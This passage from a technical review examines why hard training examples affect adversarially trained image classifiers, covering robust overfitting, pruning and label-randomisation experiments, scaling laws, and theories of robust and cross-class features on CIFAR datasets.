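Lee and colleagues isolated the late stage more directly in a small experiment with 10,000 hard images and 10,000 random ones. They trained on all 20,000 until the learning-rate cut, then continued on all of them, only the hard ones, or only the random ones. Robust test accuracy rose when they continued on only the random images, even though this halved the training data, and fell in the other two cases. In a similar experiment with 5,000 images of each kind, dropping the hard ones at epoch 100 improved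 both standard and adversarial training, with a larger improvement in adversarial training.

In another comparison, they did remove hard images from the start, and they reported accuracy at the final epoch. Leaving out the 5,000 hardest raised accuracy under A³ from 46.1% to 48.8% for PGD training and from 46.7% to 48.8% for TRADES. Those gains are about three times as large as those from removing the same number of images at epoch 90. But the pruning curves use each model's best checkpoint, before robust overfitting has reduced accuracy as much as it eventually will, so a model at its final epoch has more lost accuracy to recover.

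Early stopping recovers more accuracy than removing the hard examples. A network trained on all the images reached 51.8% at its best checkpoint, three points above the final accuracy of the network trained without the hard ones. The two sets of runs may not share a training schedule, so the exact difference means little. Still, keeping the best checkpoint seems to achieve most of what removal achieves at the end of training, without discarding any data.

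### Random labels

If the true labels of hard images teach a model something about robustness, replacing them with random labels should lower its robust accuracy. Lee and colleagues tried this on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images, from the first epoch. These are results at the final epoch:

| Treatment of the 5,000 hardest images | PGD training, clean | PGD training, A³ | TRADES, clean | TRADES, A³ |
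|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 86.8% | 46.1% | 84.8% | 46.7% |
| Random labels | 82.3% | 45.7% | 82.1% | 46.2% |
| Images removed | 86.0% | 48.8% | 84.7% | 48.8% |

With PGD training, giving the hard examples random labels instead of their true ones lowers clean accuracy by 4.5 points but accuracy under A³ by only 0.4. Fitting a wrong label should do at least as much harm as fitting the right one, so if the true labels helped robustness a lot, replacing them would cause a large drop. By this reasoning, the true labels add at most about 0.4 points of accuracy under A³, while including the images in training at all lowers it by 2.7.

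The same table shows why clean accuracy is a bad guide to the effect on robustness. Removing the images lowers clean accuracy by less than a point, and mislabelling them lowers it by more than four. The model therefore applies something it learns from these images to others, but very little of that effect remains under attack.

Lee and Chung ran a similar test on their "unlearnable" images, which all of their models misclassify under attack even at the best epoch. They randomised the labels of these images, kept the labels of the learnable ones, and trained a ResNet-18 with PGD. Robust test accuracy rose and fell along almost the same curve as with the true labels. This adds to the previous result because the curve covers the whole run, including the peak, when no model had yet fitted the unlearnable images.

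As a control, they randomised the labels of the same number of learnable images, and robust accuracy fell severely. They conclude that the learnable images contain the robust features that matter and that the unlearnable ones act as noise. But the comparison isn't quite fair. A typical cat labelled "truck" sits among thousands of typical cats, so fitting it disturbs the model's predictions where many test images lie, whereas an unusual cat has fewer neighbours. Some of the difference between the two results may therefore come from where the images lie, even if both kinds have equally useful features.

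Their other experiment has a different weakness. It replaced up to 20% of the learnable images with unlearnable ones, so it removed easy images as well as adding hard ones, and Lee and colleagues' results show that losing easy images lowers robust accuracy on its own. But students of the Chen teacher stayed about equally robust through the same swaps, so the loss of learnable images probably wasn't the main problem, unless the teacher's soft labels made up for it.

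### Atypical images in CIFAR-100

Xu and colleagues used a different dataset, CIFAR-100, and a different measure of difficulty, memorisation score. They used this score to select atypical training images, then took the test images whose correct classification depends on them. If memorising atypical images helps, it should help on these test images in particular.

A ResNet-18 and a wide residual network trained with PGD for 200 epochs both fitted practically all the clean atypical training images. Under attack, the ResNet-18 fitted about 80% of them and the wide network nearly all. On the matching atypical test images, clean accuracy rose gradually to about 40%, but robust accuracy stayed near 10% from the early epochs onward.

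Xu and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data. Robustness takes many more examples to learn than clean accuracy does, and an unusual kind of plate may appear only once or twice in the training set. On this account, a hard image could have good robust features and a model could still learn almost nothing about them from it. More images of the same kind would then help, but they would not if the images had no robust features.

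They next tested how training on atypical images affects accuracy on typical ones. They trained on all the images with a memorisation score below 0.02, plus none, 20% or all of the atypical images. Without any atypical images, the ResNet-18's accuracy on typical test images was 92% on clean images and 52% under PGD. With all the atypical images included, it was 85% and 44%. The drop didn't occur in standard training.

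A loss of eight points is the largest harm in any of these experiments, but two choices make it look larger than it would be in practice. The figures come from the last epochs, when robust overfitting is at its worst, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping might avoid the problem. Their typical test set also leaves out every image that depends noticeably on an atypical training image, which excludes the test images most likely to benefit. This exclusion matters a great deal for clean accuracy, but probably little for robust accuracy, which stayed near 10% on those images anyway.

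Xu and colleagues blame the atypical images that resemble another class, such as the plate that looks like an apple. They report that the average "cosine distance" between the features of images from different classes falls from 0.66 to 0.59 when the atypical images are included. A fall in distance would support their explanation, but the formula they give is for cosine similarity, which is high when features are alike. If the numbers follow that formula, the classes moved further apart, which is evidence against their explanation.

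### What the model loses

Robust overfitting could mean that a model forgets what certain objects look like, or that it still recognises them but becomes easier to fool. Lee and Chung compared the best and last checkpoints of the same ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-10 test images, under 20-step PGD:

| Test images | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at both checkpoints | 34.4% | 40.2% |
| Correct at the best, wrong at the last | 10.2% | 7.3% |
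| Wrong at the best, correct at the last | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Wrong at both | 52.1% | 48.7% |

In the late epochs of PGD training, the model loses robustness on 10.2% of the test images and gains it on 3.3%, a net loss of 6.9 percentage points. Late training therefore makes some new images robust, which an average doesn't show. Fitting hard examples may produce these gains, but the comparison doesn't trace them to particular training images.

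The last checkpoint still classifies over 95% of the lost images correctly without an attack, but its accuracy on them drops steeply as the attack budget grows and approaches zero at 8/255. Accuracy has to be low at 8/255 because the group contains only images that fail at that budget, but nothing in the definition requires high clean accuracy. The decision boundary has moved closer to these images without crossing most of them. This explains why clean accuracy can stay flat or even rise while robust accuracy falls, a pattern Rice and colleagues first observed.

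### Why held-out hard images score zero

The most striking evidence for the memorisation view comes from Lee and colleagues, who left the 5,000 hardest images out of training and measured 0% robust accuracy on them. In their comparison, a model classifies the 5,000 easiest images fairly well under attack even if it has never seen them.

Much of that contrast follows from how they chose the images. A network that scores 51.8% under A³ gets about 48% of unseen images wrong. If the training images are like the test images, such a network would misclassify roughly 24,000 of the 50,000 under attack if they were held out. The hardest 5,000 are the extreme of that group, because they are the images that a model gets wrong most often during training. A second model that has never trained on them should therefore score close to zero on them whether or not they have robust features, just as it should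 score high on the easiest 5,000.

A better test is whether training on some hard images makes a model more robust on other hard images. One could split the 10,000 hardest images in half, train on one half and the rest of CIFAR-10, and test on the other half. Xu and colleagues' experiment comes close to this test. It supports Lee and colleagues' conclusion, since atypical training images did not improve robust accuracy on the test images that resemble them. However, Xu and colleagues matched training and test images by their influence in standard training, so they would not have paired two images that share a robust feature but no feature that a standard model relies on.

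### Removing images by their current loss

*Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2022) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Under a weak attack, where robust overfitting doesn't occur, nearly all training images have a small loss. Under a strong attack, many have small losses and many have large ones. Either group could cause the overfitting, so the researchers removed each in turn while training a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

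Removing small-loss images from the start of training eliminated robust overfitting, while removing large-loss images from about epoch 100 left it largely in place. Yu and colleagues conclude that the small-loss images cause robust overfitting. In their view, the network becomes so robust that the attack on these images is no longer strong enough to teach it anything, and continuing to fit them makes the network worse.

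Yu and colleagues may be blaming the same images as Liu and colleagues, even though this result seems to support GAIRAT and contradict everything above. Yu and colleagues sort images by their current loss, whereas Liu and colleagues sort them by their average loss over the whole run. Suppose an image has a loss of 2.5 for 100 epochs and 0.1 for the next 100. Its average is 1.3, which could easily place it among the harder images, but from epoch 100 onward it also counts as a small-loss image.

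A further experiment by Yu and colleagues makes this likely. They separated the images that the model had already fitted to a small loss before the learning-rate cut from those it fitted only afterwards. The overfitting came mainly from the second group. Removing an image once its loss is small stops the model from fitting it further, and the model would memorise a hard image during that further fitting.

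It is harder to explain why removing large-loss images didn't work, given that Lee and colleagues improved robustness by removing hard images at epoch 90. The likely reason is that Lee and colleagues removed a fixed set permanently. Yu and colleagues present their removal experiments as a special case of a general algorithm that checks each image's current loss in each batch. If the experiments worked this way, a hard image would leave training while its loss was large and return once its loss dropped below the threshold. That can happen without training on the image itself, because the model is still learning from others. Images just below the threshold would also stay in throughout. Permanently removing the images with large loss at epoch 100 would show whether this accounts for the difference.

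If the flat curve was measured only with PGD, it isn't enough to show that training without small-loss images preserves robustness. Dropping images once the model fits them is close to what GAIRAT does, and GAIRAT led under PGD but trailed under AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues don't recommend removing small-loss images, since that shrinks the training set. Their method, MLCAT, keeps these images but raises their loss, either by rescaling it or by perturbing the model's weights. They report that it eliminates robust overfitting and improves robustness.

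### Hard images as targets for the attack

The best evidence that hard examples help robustness comes from *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing all Examples*. Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024) trained on every image but attacked only some of them, and found that robustness learned on the attacked images carried over to the others. Attacking hard examples tended to transfer robustness better than attacking easy ones, though this tendency weakened on more complex datasets.

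This suggests that hard images can help a model learn robustness. It doesn't contradict the removal experiments, because the easy images are present in both cases and only the choice of which images to perturb differs. A model trained on clean easy images may already have fairly wide margins around them, so attacking them adds little. The result is harder to reconcile with *Robust Alignment*, where weakening the attack on boundary examples hardly affected robustness. However, that experiment changed the attack on a much smaller group of images, which the model still classified correctly.

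*Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (Ge et al., 2023) sorts examples by their effect on accuracy and on robustness, and finds that different examples matter most for each. Lee and colleagues' pruning results are consistent with this. Their hardest images help clean accuracy but hurt robust accuracy, while their easiest images help robust accuracy with almost no benefit to clean accuracy. Researchers therefore need to decide which accuracy they want to improve before they can use a ranking from easy to hard to choose how to treat an image.

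### An experiment that could settle it

No published comparison holds everything constant except the hard images. Lee and colleagues' pruning experiments come closest, but they lack a control that removes the same number of random images, which would separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of having less data.

A decisive version would first use separate training runs to identify the hardest 10% of CIFAR-10, and have people check the labels so that mislabelled images aren't mistaken for rare ones. It would then train on the full dataset and on three altered versions: one without the hard images, one without an equal number of random images, and one that keeps the hard images but doesn't perturb them. Each alteration would be tested both from the start of training and, in separate runs, from just before the learning-rate cut. With five random seeds per condition, this comes to 35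 training runs, which would take about ten weeks on one graphics processor at the speed of Lee and colleagues' runs.

The evaluation would have to use AutoAttack, at both the last epoch and the best epoch on held-out images, and report easy and hard test images separately. If training without the hard images beats training on the full dataset even at the best epoch, by more than the variation between seeds, then the hard images do harm that early stopping can't prevent. If the advantage appears only at the last epoch, they cause robust overfitting, but early stopping avoids the harm. Training with the hard images left unperturbed would show whether the harm comes from the images or from the attack on them. On present evidence, the second outcome is more likely on CIFAR-10, though removing the hard images may still give a gain of up to about a point at the best epoch.

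## Does the difficulty lie in the example or in the learner?

Removing hard images probably improves a mid-sized network's best epoch on CIFAR-10 by at most about a point. Whether removal would still help a larger network with more data depends on why the images are hard. If the cause is in the images themselves, dropping them or softening their labels makes sense for any model. But if the learner lacks capacity, data or guidance, those measures only compensate for the shortage, and it would be better to fix it.

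The answer may differ from one hard image to another. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, separate noise, such as wrong labels, from atypical images, which are valid but rare within their class. They say current theories of memorisation confuse the two. A picture of a cat labelled "dog" has the wrong label however large the model or the dataset, but a picture of an unusual plate might become easy to learn with more data.

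### Agreement between networks

The usual argument that the difficulty lies in the images is that the same ones are hard for different networks. Dong and colleagues compared loss rankings from a wide residual network and the much smaller ResNet-18, both adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, and found a Kendall coefficient of 0.78. Ignoring ties, this means that the two rankings put a pair of images in the same order about 89% of the time. For two networks with the same architecture, the figure is about 92%, so changing the architecture makes little difference.

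Ramesh and colleagues plot input-gradient scores from ResNet-18 against scores from VGG-16, an older design without residual connections. They treat the ranking as a stable property of the dataset and compute it once, with a single model. They show the match in a plot without giving a correlation coefficient, so it is hard to compare with the result from Dong and colleagues.

Even when examples have the same difficulty ranking in different networks, a better learner might still remove the difficulty. Suppose three images have losses of 0.5, 1 and 3 in a small network and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 in a large one. The rankings match, but the large network's highest loss is below the small network's lowest. The networks also share a training set, so a kind of image that is rare in CIFAR-10 is rare for both. High agreement rules out chance as the main cause of difficulty, but it is equally consistent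 with a shortage of data and a flaw in the images.

### What changes with the perturbation budget

The same images can be easy or hard depending on how far the attacker may change them. Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 at seven perturbation budgets from 0 to 10/255 and tested each model at its training budget. Robust overfitting was pronounced at the large budgets but didn't occur at the small ones. They saw the same pattern on other datasets and architectures, and Dong and colleagues saw it with both TRADES and plain adversarial training.

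Almost every example becomes hard to fit when the perturbations are very large. Dong and colleagues found that at a perturbation size of 32/255, neither plain PGD training nor TRADES could fit the true labels of all the attacked training images. At 64/255, a quarter of the full colour range, PGD training didn't converge and TRADES reached only about 50% training accuracy.

Difficulty therefore can't be a property of the image alone. But the perturbation budget is part of the task, and a smaller one makes the task easier without improving the learner. The budget results are also evidence against the idea that most hard images are mislabelled, because a wrong label is wrong at every budget.

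Even that conclusion needs care. Lee and Chung found that the set of images that no ResNet-18 classifies correctly under attack at its best epoch almost disappears at 2/255, but the networks may have memorised some of the images that leave the set, without the harm to robustness that memorising them does at 8/255. Without robust overfitting, the best epoch probably comes late in training, when the network has had time to memorise its training set, including wrong labels. Memorisation is also easier at small budgets. Dong and colleagues found that PGD training on random labels failed except at 1/255, where it converged.

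### Attacked images that people misread

An attack can also change an image so much that its label no longer fits. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this with the CIFAR-10 model that held the record at the time, at 73.7% under AutoAttack. They showed three people and GPT-4 the 2,629 attacked test images that the model got wrong. The people then classified the clean versions too.

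On average, the three people named the right class for about 64% of the attacked images. If they also classified correctly every image that the model did, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if two of the four raters got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid. Some showed no clear object, and in 39% the attack had produced something that the model and most of the people put in the same wrong class.

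These 727 images make up 7% of the test set and 28% of the model's errors. For the other 72% of its errors, at least some raters could still see the right class, so the images contained the information and the model failed to use it. By this count, most of the errors come from the learner, even in a very robust model.

The study is small, and all three participants belonged to the research team. They were about 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the clean ones, which implies that they misread roughly an eighth of the clean versions, so some of the 727 images may have been unclear before the attack. On the other hand, the attack targeted the network, and one designed to fool people might have fooled them more often.

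Whether an attacked image still shows its class also depends on the model under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and colleagues (2023), who found that people are easier to fool with perturbations made against a robust network. An attack on a robust network has to alter the visible object, while faint patterns that people ignore can fool a weak one. Most research on hard examples uses ResNet-18 models, which get about half the test images wrong under AutoAttack. Invalid images probably explain a smaller share of these models' errors.

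Less is known about training images. Bartoldson and colleagues show one picture of a horse that looks like something between a horse and a dog after the 10-step PGD attack used in training, and suggest that removing such images from training might help. Dong and colleagues found that training images with a high loss under attack are difficult to recognise and may be mislabelled. Neither observation shows how many hard training images have these problems.

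### More data and larger models

Schmidt and colleagues first argued theoretically that robustness takes many more examples than clean accuracy, in the 2018 paper *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They also showed that a model can fit nearly all its attacked training images and still do much worse on attacked test images. If they are right, many images may be hard to learn only because 50,000 training examples are too few.

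Researchers have since been able to test this with generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets of eight sizes on between 5 and 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images and fitted a formula for the loss:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.23}} + E$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. A tenfold increase in either one cuts its term by a little over 40%. $E$ is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data. $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the generated images.

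The table shows the results of applying their fitted constants, and their conversion from loss to accuracy, to a network with 366 million parameters and to the two limits. The accuracies are for a 40-step PGD attack, under which accuracy is about a percentage point higher than under AutoAttack.

| Model and data | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 366 million parameters, 5 million images | 63% |
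| 366 million parameters, 500 million images | 74% |
| No limit on either, quality of their best generator | 84% |
| No limit on either, perfect generated images | 90% |

The second row describes their record model, whose measured accuracy is close to the prediction. The formula attributes about 10 of that model's 26 points of error to limited size and data, and 6 to imperfect generated images. The other 10 would remain at any scale. On this reading, more than half of the model's error comes from the learner and its data.

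However, the last 10 points are not necessarily due to the images. The formula describes one family of networks and one training method, and a different learner could have a different limit. The limit also comes from a very long extrapolation, since reaching the human level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations by the paper's estimate, roughly a billion times as many as its largest run. The limit is close to the human accuracy of 90.5%, but that figure comes from only three raters, so the match may be luck.

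Data seems to matter more than capacity at the current scale. A network with 79 million parameters and more training images was about a point more robust than the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters and used the same training compute. This is some evidence against the argument behind GAIRAT that hard examples result from limited capacity. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7% under AutoAttack, so a model can be very robust without training directly on any of CIFAR-10's own hard images. However, the generators had learned from CIFAR-10, so their images may contain some of the same information as those hard images.

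Progress since then has been slow. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, has 75.3% robust accuracy. That is only 1.6 points above the record model from Bartoldson and colleagues, which has the same architecture. The ten most robust models average 93.7% clean accuracy, almost six points below the best standard model, so scale has raised both robust and clean accuracy without closing the gap in clean accuracy.

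*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) varies the number of generated CIFAR-10 images from none to 50 million and finds that adding more still matters. It also mentions reports that some methods designed to reduce robust overfitting improve robustness but lower clean accuracy when training includes generated images. Remedies for hard examples may therefore help less when data is plentiful, although that comparison didn't include DPLS or most of the other methods covered earlier.

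### Following the same images

A higher average doesn't show whether the hard images became easier, because the model might have become more robust only on images of medium difficulty. Bartoldson and colleagues trained 233 combinations of model and dataset, which would be a good basis for tracking individual images, but they fitted their formulas to average loss.

Lee and Chung's sets of images that no model learns robustly come closer to an answer. ResNet-18's set contains 5,217 images and the wide network's contains 1,697, so at least 3,520 of ResNet-18's images are missing from the wide network's set. ResNet-18's failure on at least two-thirds of its hard images is therefore not inevitable.

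But a wide network may get these images right because it memorises them sooner. All of them were in its training set, so the counts don't show whether it learned better features or just memorised faster. A better test would score each image under attack using models that had never trained on it, as the C-score does for clean images, and repeat this for several sizes of model and dataset. An image that stays hard at every size, and that people also misread under attack, would be a good candidate for removal. If an image becomes easy as the dataset grows, it was hard only because the smaller datasets had too few similar examples.

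### Classes that resemble each other

Hard examples are also concentrated in certain classes. In CIFAR-10, for example, models under attack often confuse cats and dogs. This is partly because the two look alike at 32 by 32 pixels, but how the model divides the unclear cases between the two classes depends on training.

Both effects appear in a simple case. Suppose a model sees only one number per image, which averages −1 for cats and +1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class, and an attacker can shift it by 0.5. With the boundary at 0, robust accuracy is 69% for both classes. Moving the boundary to 0.25 raises it to 77% for cats and lowers it to 60% for dogs. No boundary improves both, because the overlap between the classes limits the average. Only a feature that separates the classes more widely could improve both.

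The class-wise label experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows a similar pattern. They used sharper labels for hard classes and softer labels for easy ones. This made the two weakest classes much more robust but hardly changed average robustness, so the other eight classes must have lost about 1.5 points each on average. The images and the network were the same, so much of the two classes' weakness came from how training divided robustness between classes. Results were similar with MobileNet-V2.

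Zhao and colleagues nevertheless trace the imbalance mainly to the images. They support this with a two-class result, in which training both classes with equally soft labels leaves a higher error on the hard one. Because the result assumes that one class is harder, it can't show why. The small change in the average is better evidence for their view, because it suggests that this method mostly redistributes robustness among classes. It doesn't rule out that more data or better features would help the weak classes without hurting the others.

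### ImageNet and language models

There is little evidence from larger images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites a finding that larger models generally reach higher robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, but this is again an average. In the most relevant test, Ramesh and colleagues used TRADES to train on either the easiest images or the same number of randomly selected ones. Their datasets included ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The table shows robust accuracy under 20-step PGD after training on the easy images minus robust accuracy after training on the random ones, in percentage points. The perturbation budget was 4/255 for ImageNet-100 and 8/255 for the other two datasets.

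| Dataset | 5% of images kept | 20% kept | 40% kept | 60% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +4.6 | +2.4 | +2.0 | +1.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | +4.9 | +5.9 | +4.4 | +3.1 |
| ImageNet-100 | +3.2 | +1.9 | −1.1 | – |

The advantage has to shrink eventually, because the two selections are identical once they include every image. But that doesn't explain why it becomes negative on ImageNet-100, where a random selection that includes hard images works better once the model has 40% of the data. We would expect this if hard images become useful when a model has enough other images to learn from. However, the reversal is a single difference of about a point, and the ImageNet-100 figures include no measure of variation.

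None of these experiments involves a language model. Bartoldson and colleagues mention large language models only to point out the compute required, since even a moderately robust CIFAR-10 classifier took more than $10^{21}$ operations to train. The survey by Li and colleagues covers memorisation in language models, but there it deals with models that reproduce private text from their training data, a different problem from fitting a label under attack. Repeating the budget experiments on text would first require a measure of how much an attacker may change a sentence, because words have no direct equivalent of 8/255 per pixel value.

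## Which features do robust models learn, and which do they lose?

An image may be hard to learn because it lacks robust features, or because the network fails to learn the ones that are there. Researchers can't easily distinguish these cases by accuracy alone, so some study the features themselves, either in simplified models that they can solve mathematically or inside trained networks. The theory explains fairly well why adversarial training favours robust features, but what a network loses during robust overfitting is much less clear.

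### Strong, sparse features and weak, dense ones

In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) study how a small convolutional network learns artificial images made of patches. A few patches contain the class's robust feature at strength $\alpha$, and many more contain its non-robust feature at a lower strength $\beta$. In a picture of a cat, the robust feature might be an ear in one place, and the non-robust feature a faint texture spread over the whole image. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ lies between $\beta$ and $\alpha$, so an attack can erase the texture but only weaken the ear.

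Let $A$ be the network's weight on the robust feature and $B$ its weight on the non-robust one. Both start close to zero, where the network's response is roughly cubic, and early in standard training they grow at each step by

$$\Delta A \propto A^2 \sum \alpha^3, \qquad \Delta B \propto B^2 \sum \beta^3,$$

with each sum running over the patches that contain the feature. In one simulation, Li and Li used a single robust patch of strength 2 and 15 non-robust patches of strength 1. The sums are then 8 and 15, so from equal starts the non-robust weight grows almost twice as fast. The lead compounds because growth depends on the square of the weight. When $B$ takes off, $A$ has only about doubled. The network soon classifies the training images correctly, the gradient fades, and $A$ stays small.

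This outcome depends on the texture being common enough. If the robust patch had a strength of 3, its sum would be 27, and the non-robust feature would have to appear in more than 27 patches to exceed that.

Adversarial training begins in much the same way. Li and Li use a one-step attack that is weak while the weights are small, because small weights produce small gradients. As $B$ grows, so does the attack on the non-robust feature, until it erases that feature from the training images and $B$ stops growing. The robust feature keeps a strength of at least $\alpha-\epsilon$, so its weight continues to grow:

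$$\Delta A \propto A^2 \sum (\alpha-\epsilon)^3$$

With the simulation's budget of 1.2, this sum is 0.51, compared with 8 without an attack, but the non-robust feature now contributes almost nothing. The simulated network reached perfect clean accuracy while its robust accuracy was still zero. Robust accuracy began to rise around epoch 150.

### When the robust feature is weak or absent

Li and Li assume that nearly every image has a strong robust feature, so their theorems don't cover hard examples. Their growth formula still suggests what would happen to such examples. The table gives the contribution of one robust patch, $(\alpha-\epsilon)^3$, at the simulation's budget and at a quarter of it.

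| Strength of the robust feature | Contribution at ε = 1.2 | Contribution at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 4.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.027 | 1.7 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 0 (absent) | 0 | 0 |

At the full budget, the network learns about a nineteenth as much from an image with a feature of strength 1.5 as from a typical image. GAIRAT-style weighting could make up for that with a weight of 19. If the feature is no stronger than the budget, no weight helps, but reducing the budget does. In this model, demanding less robustness is therefore the better approach for images with weak robust features. If an image has no robust feature, the network can only fit noise, as in the memorisation view.

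The network can also learn a feature from easy images and then use it on a harder one, if some of the feature survives the attack. The formula describes only early training. Li and Li prove that by the end of training, the network fits all its attacked training images and has almost no robust test error. Robust overfitting doesn't occur in this model, so the model can't explain why fitting hard images late in training would do harm.

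### Testing the theory on real images

To test the theory on real datasets, Li and Li built images that isolate one kind of feature. For each original image, they searched for another that produced the same activity in the last feature layer of a reference network. They built a "non-robust" dataset using a reference network with standard training, and a "robust" dataset using one with adversarial training. They then measured how well newly trained networks classified each dataset.

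| Dataset | Training | Accuracy on non-robust features | Accuracy on robust features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 91.8% | 61.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 10.9% | 67.9% |
| SVHN | Standard | 73.9% | 65.4% |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 35.5% | 77.0% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Standard | 88.1% | 44.6% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Adversarial | 39.5% | 69.2% |

The changes in accuracy on CIFAR-10 match the theory in direction, but less well in size. Adversarial training reduces accuracy on non-robust features almost to chance, but raises accuracy on robust features by less than seven points. The standard network already scores 61% on robust features, which it should barely have learned according to the theory. Standard training may learn many robust features and rely on non-robust ones as well, or some non-robust patterns may remain in the "robust" images.

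The test is also somewhat circular, because it uses the reference networks to define which features count as robust. A high score partly means that two networks with the same kind of training respond alike.

A targeted attack by Li and Li gives less ambiguous evidence. They perturbed dog images to imitate the features of cats. Against a standard network, imitating non-robust features worked 80% of the time and imitating robust ones about 10%. Against an adversarially trained network, imitating robust features worked better, at 26% compared with 15% for non-robust ones.

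### Measuring the features that classes share

Some robust features, such as a deer's antlers, identify a single class, while others, such as wheels, appear in several. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) call the shared ones cross-class features and argue that a network loses them during robust overfitting.

Their measurement uses the network's last layer, where the logit of class $i$ is a weighted sum of features:

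$$f_i(x) = \sum_j g_j(x)\, W_{ij}$$

Here $g_j(x)$ is the activity of feature $j$ on image $x$, and $W_{ij}$ is its weight for class $i$. The terms of the sum form the attribution vector, whose entries are the amounts each feature adds to the logit. Wei and colleagues average this vector over the attacked test images of each class and compare classes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

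Suppose the features are wheels, a car's roof and a truck's cargo box, and the average vectors are (2, 3, 0) for cars and (2, 0, 3) for trucks. Their cosine similarity is 4/13, or 0.31. If the model relies half as much on wheels for both classes, the vectors become (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), and the similarity falls to 0.10.

The class attribution similarity (CAS) is the sum of the positive similarities between all pairs of different classes. Each pair counts twice, so the maximum for ten classes is 90. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10.

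| Training budget | CAS at epoch 10 | CAS at best epoch | CAS at last epoch | Robust accuracy at epoch 10 | Best robust accuracy | Last robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 29.8% | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 23.8% | 31.3% | 28.1% |

With a perturbation limit of 8/255, the average similarity between two classes drops from about 0.28 at the best epoch to 0.10 at the end of training. At 2/255, where there is little robust overfitting, the similarities barely change. Wei and colleagues found the same decline on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with a different type of perturbation limit, and in a vision transformer. They also found it when they compared individual images instead of class averages.

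They illustrate the change with Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that most influence an output. In one picture of a car, the best checkpoint responds to the whole car, including the wheels, while the last checkpoint responds only to the roof and misclassifies the attacked image. They acknowledge that not every image shows such a recognisable pattern.

### Why a one-hot label discourages sharing

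A feature shared by two classes helps a network classify images only if there is a third class that lacks it. Wheels are equal evidence for cars and trucks, so they can't help the network choose between the two, but they do help it rule out ships.

For example, two networks might classify the same attacked image of a car. In the first, the wheels add two units of evidence for "car" and two for "truck", and the roof adds one unit for "car". In the second, the wheels add nothing, and the roof adds all three units for "car". The soft label in the table assigns 0.7 to "car" and 0.3 to "truck".

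| | Uses wheels | Ignores wheels |
|---|---|---|
| Logits for car, truck and ship | 3, 2, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |
| Probability of "car" | 71% | 91% |
| Loss with a one-hot label | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Loss with the soft label | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Probability of "ship" if an attack hides the roof | 6% | 33% |

The one-hot label counts any probability given to "truck" as an error, so it favours the network that ignores wheels, while the soft label favours using them. If a stronger attack hides the roof, the network that ignores wheels can no longer tell a car from a ship.

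Wei and colleagues found that distillation largely prevents the decline in sharing. With a teacher, both the similarities and CAS were about the same at the last epoch as at the best one. They suggest that the teacher's labels preserve information about which classes share features.

Some soft labels lack that information. In the example, if the label gives "car" 0.8 and the other two classes 0.1 each, the model still gets a lower loss by ignoring the wheels (0.70) than by using them (0.75). This fits Dong and colleagues' finding that uniform label smoothing left much more robust overfitting than temporal ensembling, whose targets can give the wrong classes different probabilities. This difference doesn't explain why DPLS works, because DPLS also divides the remaining probability evenly.

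### A theory of shared features

Wei and colleagues support their account with a mathematical model of three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares another. Every feature has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ where it is present. Adversarial training then gives the features weights proportional to

$$w_{\text{own}} = \mu - 2\epsilon, \qquad w_{\text{shared}} = \mu - 2\epsilon - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}},$$

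or zero where the second expression is negative. The $2\epsilon$ appears because an attacker can weaken evidence for the right class and strengthen evidence for a wrong one. The shared features get a further penalty because each wrong class shares a different feature with the right one. The attacker can push the image towards whichever wrong class has more support by chance.

With $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the model stops using shared features once the training budget exceeds 0.36. This loss of shared features agrees with the lower peak CAS at larger budgets. Label smoothing of 10% raises the threshold from 0.36 to 0.41.

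A second theorem states that shared features help robust classification, so dropping them would be a mistake. But its proof compares the right class with only one wrong class at a time, whereas a correct prediction has to beat both. The difference is large enough to reverse the conclusion:

| Budget | Features used | Beats one given rival | Beats both rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Own only | 88% | 88% |
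| 0.2 | Own and shared, equally weighted | 96% | 92% |
| 0.4 | Own only | 66% | 66% |
| 0.4 | Own and shared, equally weighted | 71% | 57% |

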